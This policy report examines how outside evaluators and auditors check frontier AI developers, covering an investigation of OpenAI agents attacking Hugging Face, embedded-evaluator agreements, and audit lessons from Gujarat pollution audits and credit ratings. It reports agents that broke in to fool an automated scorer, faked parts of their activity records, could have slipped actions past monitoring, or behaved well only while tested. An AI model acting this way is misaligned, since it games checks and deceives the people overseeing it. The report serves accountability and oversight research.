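Publicly known cases can overstate or understate how often companies keep costly promises. Suppose companies faced 20 costly decisions in a year, keeping their promise in 8 and breaking it in 12. If they announced 6 of the 8 and reporters discovered 3 of the 12, promises would appear to be kept two-thirds of the time, when the true rate was 40%. If companies instead announced 2 of the 8 and reporters discovered 6 of the 12, the apparent rate would be a quarter. A framework that works well may leave nothing to report, for instance when a team drops a risky project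 before it has a name or a launch date.

Some breaches are also much easier to find than others. Anyone could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, but only OpenAI's staff could know that its monitoring did not cover every test, and the company admitted this only after an accident. The public also knows that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model only because of that accident. If the model had not caused trouble at Hugging Face, OpenAI could have cancelled it, kept it or used it internally without anyone outside the company knowing.

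## What outside evaluators of frontier developers have been able to see and change

Frontier developers sometimes let outside evaluators test unreleased models, read internal records and question staff. These evaluators have found flaws, and companies say they have fixed many of them. But the company usually has a large say in what evaluators may examine and publish.

### How an assessment works, and how the company can shape it

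Before their outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about what its agents did, why, and whether they hid it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that six of these resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The test did contribute, because an estimated 30–40% of its tasks were impossible as set, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, so the investigators could not judge whether it was likely to happen again.

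The contract also sets the terms on confidentiality and money. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication (METR, 2026). METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

Access depends heavily on the company's cooperation. Wijk and his co-authors could not query the research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents (OpenAI said its own researchers could not either). They also had to request data from OpenAI because they could not search its systems themselves. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion, and later received almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack was organised. To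 check that this set was complete, they looked in it for the agents that had written 100 random messages from the board. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity, but they had to take OpenAI's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts.

The company also controls how much time evaluators get. OpenAI initially offered two days on its premises, then invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. The extra visits led to major revisions of the report. The team still had far too much material to read, so it delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The team caught these agents in several errors and could not rule out that some of the agents had deliberately misled it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this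 as a reason to consider the study incomplete, though the investigators disclosed the problem themselves.

The company usually reviews the draft before publication. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also commented on the draft, and the team changed some of the emphasis and tone. The investigators were able to state that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that evaluators in a separate review could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary.

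Companies may also influence when findings appear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for security flaws, because attackers could exploit an early announcement, but it also means the public may not hear of a flaw until the company says it is fixed.

Evaluators do not always get to check that assurance, as with OpenAI's unverified fixes to its monitoring.

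### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. At each higher level, the auditor checks for itself more of what it would otherwise take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What it must take on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
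|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Possible now |
| 2, moderate | Months | Key systems in more depth, internal records, staff in several departments; the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests | That the areas it sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
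| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, any process or decision, all relevant staff | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware, tamper-evident logs, sites inspected without warning | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 with heavy investment |

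Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current work reached only level 1, and that levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing, but the paper is also critical of the field's existing work. It found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and that assessments were one-off and mostly ignored how the company was run.

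In a level 1 audit, an auditor might test a system for three weeks and find no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding can be true and still give a false impression of the company. This can happen when the auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company, which Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given METR access to the final model, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's raw reasoning. But testing Sol could reveal little about the research model that did most of the attacking.

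Another problem is configuration drift, when a system changes after the audit. A company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool, so the audited system is no longer the one people use. At level 2, auditors confirm that the system they tested matches the one on sale.

The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 about $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. For a developer with $100 million in annual revenue, level 1 would cost 0.3–0.6% of that, too little to keep many serious competitors out. The estimate may be low, since the Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI in six days to study one incident.

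### What changed after outsiders looked

The clearest improvements are repairs to specific flaws. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that could sometimes have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws harmless. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says that its work with the US and UK governments strengthened its safeguards. CAISI had early access to the product but did this testing on the released version, too late to affect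 the release.

Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have also found problems that developers fixed before release. But when a developer fixes a problem just before launch, evaluators have little time to test the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5 and that its own external testers had confirmed the final safeguards blocked all known serious cyber jailbreaks. AISI could not properly test that final configuration. The model may well have been safe to release, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's word, as it would have without an outside evaluation.

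METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. This was more useful than another test of the model's abilities would have been, because OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour that earlier tests missed. If OpenAI's patches work, the review made its systems safer. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system and might eventually have found the same weaknesses, but the outside researchers found them sooner.

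The Hugging Face investigation mainly changed what people believed about the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to a test. Wijk and his co-authors concluded that the agents seemed more focused on learning how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. This matters for prevention because locking away the answers would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer. The investigators also found that about 7% of the agents had faked parts of their activity records, though only in small and obvious trials. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the assessment informed the company's analysis. It is unclear how much the assessment influenced the repairs, because those were outside the investigators'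 scope.

Companies can also fail to act in time on a danger that evaluators have identified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. The Decoder says the report documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour at the major companies. The assessment period ended in mid-March, almost four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

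METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits. Such reviews test the company's reasoning, so they are more likely to change what it claims about a model than to change the model itself. It is hard to link any of them to a delayed release or a new safeguard. They may have helped METR gain deeper access, since Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews before admitting METR's staff in October 2026.

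Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it gave Apollo and other outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. Early access makes it easier to correct a problem through further training. But OpenAI said the outside testers added "an additional layer of validation" and that it reported their findings "where possible and relevant". On those terms, Apollo could warn OpenAI about a deceptive model, but OpenAI still decided whether to release it. OpenAI released o3 and did not say in its survey response whether Apollo's testing led to any changes.

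None of these assessments is known to have stopped a release. This may be because evaluators found nothing serious enough, or because companies preferred to add a safeguard and launch on time. A company could also delay a model after a bad result without mentioning the evaluator.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms in the table come mainly from long extracts quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

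| Assessor | What it will examine | Access promised |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests missed | Versions of the model from that run, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records |
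| Transluce | How good and how complete OpenAI's alignment tests are | Six weeks; selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit, because OpenAI has stated four claims for it to test: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire's work is more like a service, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. thezvi argues that none of the four evaluators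 will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Publication terms also differ. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire will publish findings as it goes. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit because an unreleased model led the Hugging Face attack. According to ITPro, OpenAI has promised further reports and more embedded assessments.

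Apollo's agreement restricts how it can use information from OpenAI employees. If an employee says that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn what was left out. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it makes employees least useful to an assessor when they know something that the records do not show.

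Employees may also be harder to reach. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

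Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms, saying that the new arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report, and OpenAI said it dismissed them over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know better than most outsiders what it could have shown the assessors. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi thinks they could make other employees more cautious about speaking to evaluators.

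### What Anthropic offers

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

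METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted text. The arrangement gives METR a much stronger position than it had in its review of OpenAI's monitoring, and it covers Anthropic's practices as well as its models. It looks like level 2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues. It falls short of level 3, at which auditors would have full access to every model and could examine any system or decision.

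Not every outside evaluator of Anthropic has these rights. The company is creating three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Those in the middle tier get less information than METR but can publish without approval, while those in the lowest conduct narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's work unless it also gives the tier.

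Anthropic was at least partly prompted to offer these terms. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, and Anthropic later became more flexible. Both companies still choose their own reviewers. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

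Even with good access, six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in whole teams and follow a process established over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his point, since the team's AI agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis about a single week of activity. Krell still considers the arrangement a real step forward.

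### When testing causes harm

Outside testing can lead to incidents. According to an ITPro headline, "misconfigurations" by the testing firm Irregular led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. To measure how well a model can hack, testers have to give it tools and something to attack. If they accidentally leave an internet connection open, the model may attack a real company instead of the simulated one.

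Developers would not necessarily be safer testing everything themselves. The Hugging Face attack began in tests that OpenAI ran on its own systems, so the danger comes largely from testing capable models in environments that cannot contain them. But using an outside firm adds another organisation that can make a mistake. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors who work with several developers can pass on good practices. In the same way, one contractor's faulty setup can affect all its clients.

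Deep access also creates a risk of leaks. CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take secrets to rivals. A detailed list of gaps in a company's monitoring would also help anyone trying to evade it. During the monitoring review, OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. Such precautions can be reasonable even though they make it harder to work independently.

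Evaluators therefore need oversight too. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They want it mainly to keep audit quality high, but it could also require testing firms to prove their test environments are sealed before putting a dangerous model inside.

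## Field experiments and comparisons on who appoints and pays the auditor

Frontier developers choose their own outside evaluators, and there have been too few AI audits to show whether this makes the findings more lenient. Other industries have used auditors for decades. In one of them, researchers changed who appointed and paid the auditors, then checked the auditors' figures against independent measurements.

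### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would report more honestly if factories no longer chose or paid them.

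The existing rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could stay with the same plant for more than three consecutive years. An auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported at those prices. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them, but they lost.

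The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
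- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare both groups' reports with the actual levels.

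Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

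In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, which let the researchers compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the results do not simply reflect more honest firms taking the new work. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution accurately, and many did so once they had a financial reason to.

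Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This is a substantial fall, because for one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation was almost seven times the legal limit at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. But the estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

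The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed the conduct only of plants that had reason to expect punishment.

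Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that they observed only two years, and that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

### Four changes at once

The study had too few plants to test each part of the new system separately, so it shows that the package worked but not which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work, even with some re-measurement. If nobody re-measured, auditors could keep the higher fee and invent the readings as before. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

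When accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, the pollution levels they reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, after falling during the first year. This suggests that the bonus itself helped, but the researchers reassigned auditors at the same time, and no comparison group had the other three parts of the new system without the bonus. The researchers also found tentative signs that auditors in the old system reported more accurately after one of their plants had recently been re-measured.

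An AI auditor can have a financial incentive to be lenient when the developer it audits also appoints and pays it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer will drop its auditor after an honest but damaging report, costing the auditor $3 million in future fees. The expected loss is $1.5 million. If the auditor instead certifies weak safeguards, there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out and the auditor loses $10 million in other business, an expected loss of $0.5 million.

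If an outside body assigned the auditors, the developer could no longer drop one for a bad report, and honesty would become the auditor's better choice. The same would happen if the developer still chose the auditor but regular re-testing raised the chance of discovery to 20%, because the expected cost of leniency would rise to $2 million. On these figures either reform is enough, so a trial of both together could not separate their effects. But if discovery would cost the auditor only $5 million, re-testing alone would fail, since leniency would cost $1 million and save $1.5 million. A legislature that copies only one part of the Gujarat system therefore can't be sure that part will work alone.

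### Ratings, supplier factories and company accounts

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, used to charge the investors who buy bonds. Moody's switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

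S&P could have become more generous for other reasons, such as better information from the companies that now paid it. But Jiang and colleagues found higher ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. Better information would not obviously favour those bonds. Unlike the Gujarat study, however, this comparison used another agency's opinion as its benchmark, so S&P might have been too harsh before 1974 instead of too lenient afterwards.

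Other evidence on ratings supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* examines a recalibration that gave clients of Moody's and Fitch better ratings and lower borrowing costs. Afterwards, both agencies earned larger fees and gained market share. Leniency can therefore benefit an agency even when it extends to a whole class of clients and involves no corrupt bargain with any of them.

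Ratings can still be inflated when their users pay for them. Fazeli's unpublished draft *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020) found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those bonds but must hold more capital against poorly rated ones, so they also benefit from a higher rating. In AI, a company eager to deploy a powerful model may likewise prefer a lenient auditor, particularly if its insurer accepts any certificate.

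Consumer brands pay for many inspections of their suppliers' factories, and suppliers pay for others. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits that checked whether almost 6,000 suppliers followed a code of conduct. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, not the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had visited that supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

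The results on training and team make-up show that payment is only part of the problem, because an auditor with no conflict of interest can still miss violations. These findings are weaker evidence than those from Gujarat, because nobody assigned auditors to factories at random or independently counted the true violations. Suppliers who pay for their own audits may run better factories, and a factory may have fixed its problems by the time an auditor returns.

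Financial auditing in the United States follows a compromise in which companies choose their auditors but an outside body oversees the auditors. Duflo and colleagues describe how the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed companies under a private nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the American securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this. The board's oversight resembles the re-measurement in Gujarat, but without random assignment of auditors or payment from a central fund. Eleven years after the act, Duflo and colleagues did not count it as a reform that fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

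### What carries over to AI

Like pollution auditors, AI auditors probably have an incentive to please their clients, and theirs may be stronger. A Gujarati audit team could serve up to 15 plants, so it could survive losing one. An AI auditor with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one left. Strobl and Xia's finding suggests that this dependence matters. Even an unpaid evaluator, such as METR in the Hugging Face investigation, still depends on the company for permission to return.

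Re-measurement is much harder to copy for AI evaluations. A college could sample the same chimney and get a figure that both sides accepted. If a second AI evaluator disagrees with the first about whether a model would deceive its developer, the first may have been lenient, or the two may have used different but equally defensible tests, so nobody can fairly fine an auditor or dock its pay for the disagreement. A bonus for accuracy would even be harmful if "accurate" came to mean "close to what the other evaluators said", because an evaluator would lose money for reporting a new danger.

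Some questions about AI do have a true answer that a second team can check, such as whether a company's monitoring covered every training run, whether a test environment has an open internet connection, or whether a known jailbreak still works. These questions are narrower than whether a model is safe, but several bear directly on the break-ins of 2026. An inspector could re-check a random fifth of such findings, much as the colleges did, provided the company kept the tested version of the model.

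Pollution auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters for the day. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. The colleges dealt with this in factories by arriving unannounced. An embedded evaluator can do something similar by sampling records of a model's ordinary work rather than work it did for an audit.

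Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors certified by the pollution regulator wanted to join the new system than it could use. OpenAI's first four embedded assessors have different specialities, so a random draw could send experts on the inner workings of models to review a monitoring system. A public body could instead choose among the assessors competent for each task, but if there were only two, the developer would soon learn how lenient each one was. Frequent rotation would also lose much of what an evaluator learns about a company's systems. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, but Short and colleagues' result on repeat visits is a reason not to make the term too long.

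Central assignment of auditors also requires trust in whoever assigns them. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump's officials had been suspicious of the groups best suited to review frontier models because many have ties to effective altruism, whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. A government that dislikes the most competent evaluators might assign worse ones, in which case it would be safer to let developers choose their own.

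### How current designs compare

| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory, at an agreed price | The regulator, but seldom in practice | Factory and regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Colleges re-measure a fifth of readings | Factory and regulator |
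| The Accord | Developer | Not stated | Nobody named | Committee of the company's board |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | No state body has an explicit right to the full report | Developer; the public gets a summary |
| California AB 1405 | Not stated in the official summary | Not stated in the official summary | A state agency can investigate misconduct | The audited company |

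The Accord most resembles the old Gujarati system, but it has no regulator. Londono sees an advantage in letting companies choose an auditor who has no government licence, because licensing tends to be rigid. Londono may be right about licensing, since nobody yet knows which qualifications make a good AI auditor. But free choice also let factories in Gujarat shop for a favourable report. A board committee that receives the findings can insist on repairs, but it answers to the same shareholders who gain from an early launch.

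According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the developer and auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and that the developer may pay for the audit as long as payment doesn't depend on the result.

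This removes one incentive for auditors to file false reports. In Gujarat, a factory could make payment conditional on what the auditor wrote. The other incentive remains, because an Illinois developer that dislikes this year's findings can hire a different auditor next year, and auditors who want the contract will know it. The law also requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", which is sensible, but Gujarat's auditors had to be competent too and still filed false reports.

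The Illinois audit is also weak in what it measures. The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for a safety framework. The law lists subjects the framework must address, such as cybersecurity and the assessment of catastrophic risks, but the developer writes it. It is as if Gujarat had required each factory to have a particulate limit but let the factory choose the number. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Evaluators of frontier models are still developing such standards, which accountants already have.

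Illinois differs most from Gujarat in what happens to the report. Factories in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator received the readings and sometimes shut plants down. In Illinois the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days, but DLA Piper (2026) finds nothing in the law that explicitly entitles any state body to the unredacted report. Developers must keep the full version for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. If a court obtained it after an accident, a lenient auditor could be exposed, which gives auditors some reason to be careful, although the exposure would come too late to prevent that accident.

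California's AB 1405, which the governor signed alongside SB 813, regulates auditors. According to the official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on a client if another interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

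Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final summary contains neither ban. An auditor could apparently give a company a favourable report and negotiate for a job there a month later, unless the state treated the prospect of a job as a conflict of interest. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the independence rules, though the state's accountancy board would have to investigate complaints about them.

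Gujarat's experience shows the risk of relying on a register. Auditors there already needed certificates and could lose them, but almost nobody checked their readings, so the threat had little effect. California's registry could do better if employees and rivals report misconduct, or if the agency looks for it without waiting for a complaint. The registry's summary doesn't mention routine re-testing.

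The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could supply this missing part. It would do most good if it repeated a random sample of tests itself, as the colleges did, instead of only reviewing auditors' paperwork. Apart from these repeat tests, the colleges never audited the plants in the study, so they did not compete with the auditors for that work. An AI inspector would struggle to find staff who are as independent, because most people able to repeat the tests work for the developers or the evaluators. Developers would also still choose their own auditors unless the inspector had the power to assign them.

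Some of the strongest calls for accreditation come from companies that would profit from it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. She recommends disclosure of commercial ties, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Another auditor's commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), argues in its standfirst that a credible market also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

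Their interest does not make them wrong, and Gujarat's prices show this kind of undercutting, with auditors offering reports for less than the measurements cost. But accreditation can also shut out small research groups that understand frontier models well and have never applied for a certificate, and it would let the established audit firms charge more. The experiment supports checking auditors' results, not accrediting the auditors. Gujarat already had accreditation, and it did not work.

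Honest audits will probably cost more than lenient ones, as they did in Gujarat, which would add to the fixed costs that are hardest for small developers to afford. A central fund could help. If two developers, with revenues of $100 million and $20 billion, each needed a $1 million audit, a fund that charged both in proportion to revenue would collect about $10,000 from the small company and $1.99 million from the large one. The fund's main purpose would be to stop developers from paying their own auditors, but it would also remove most of the large company's cost advantage.

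## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals, nuclear power and finance

An industry body can do more than an auditor because it can write rules for its members and punish those who break them. American chemical companies set up a programme with rules but punished no one for breaking them. Nuclear operators set up their own body knowing that a federal regulator could close their plants. Stockbrokers must by law belong to a body that can put them out of business.

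### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created such a code, Responsible Care, and required its members to adopt it.

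The original programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much. It also assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Safety frameworks for AI give developers similar freedom. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

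King and Lenox's 2000 study used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members from the start, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the programme's good reputation.

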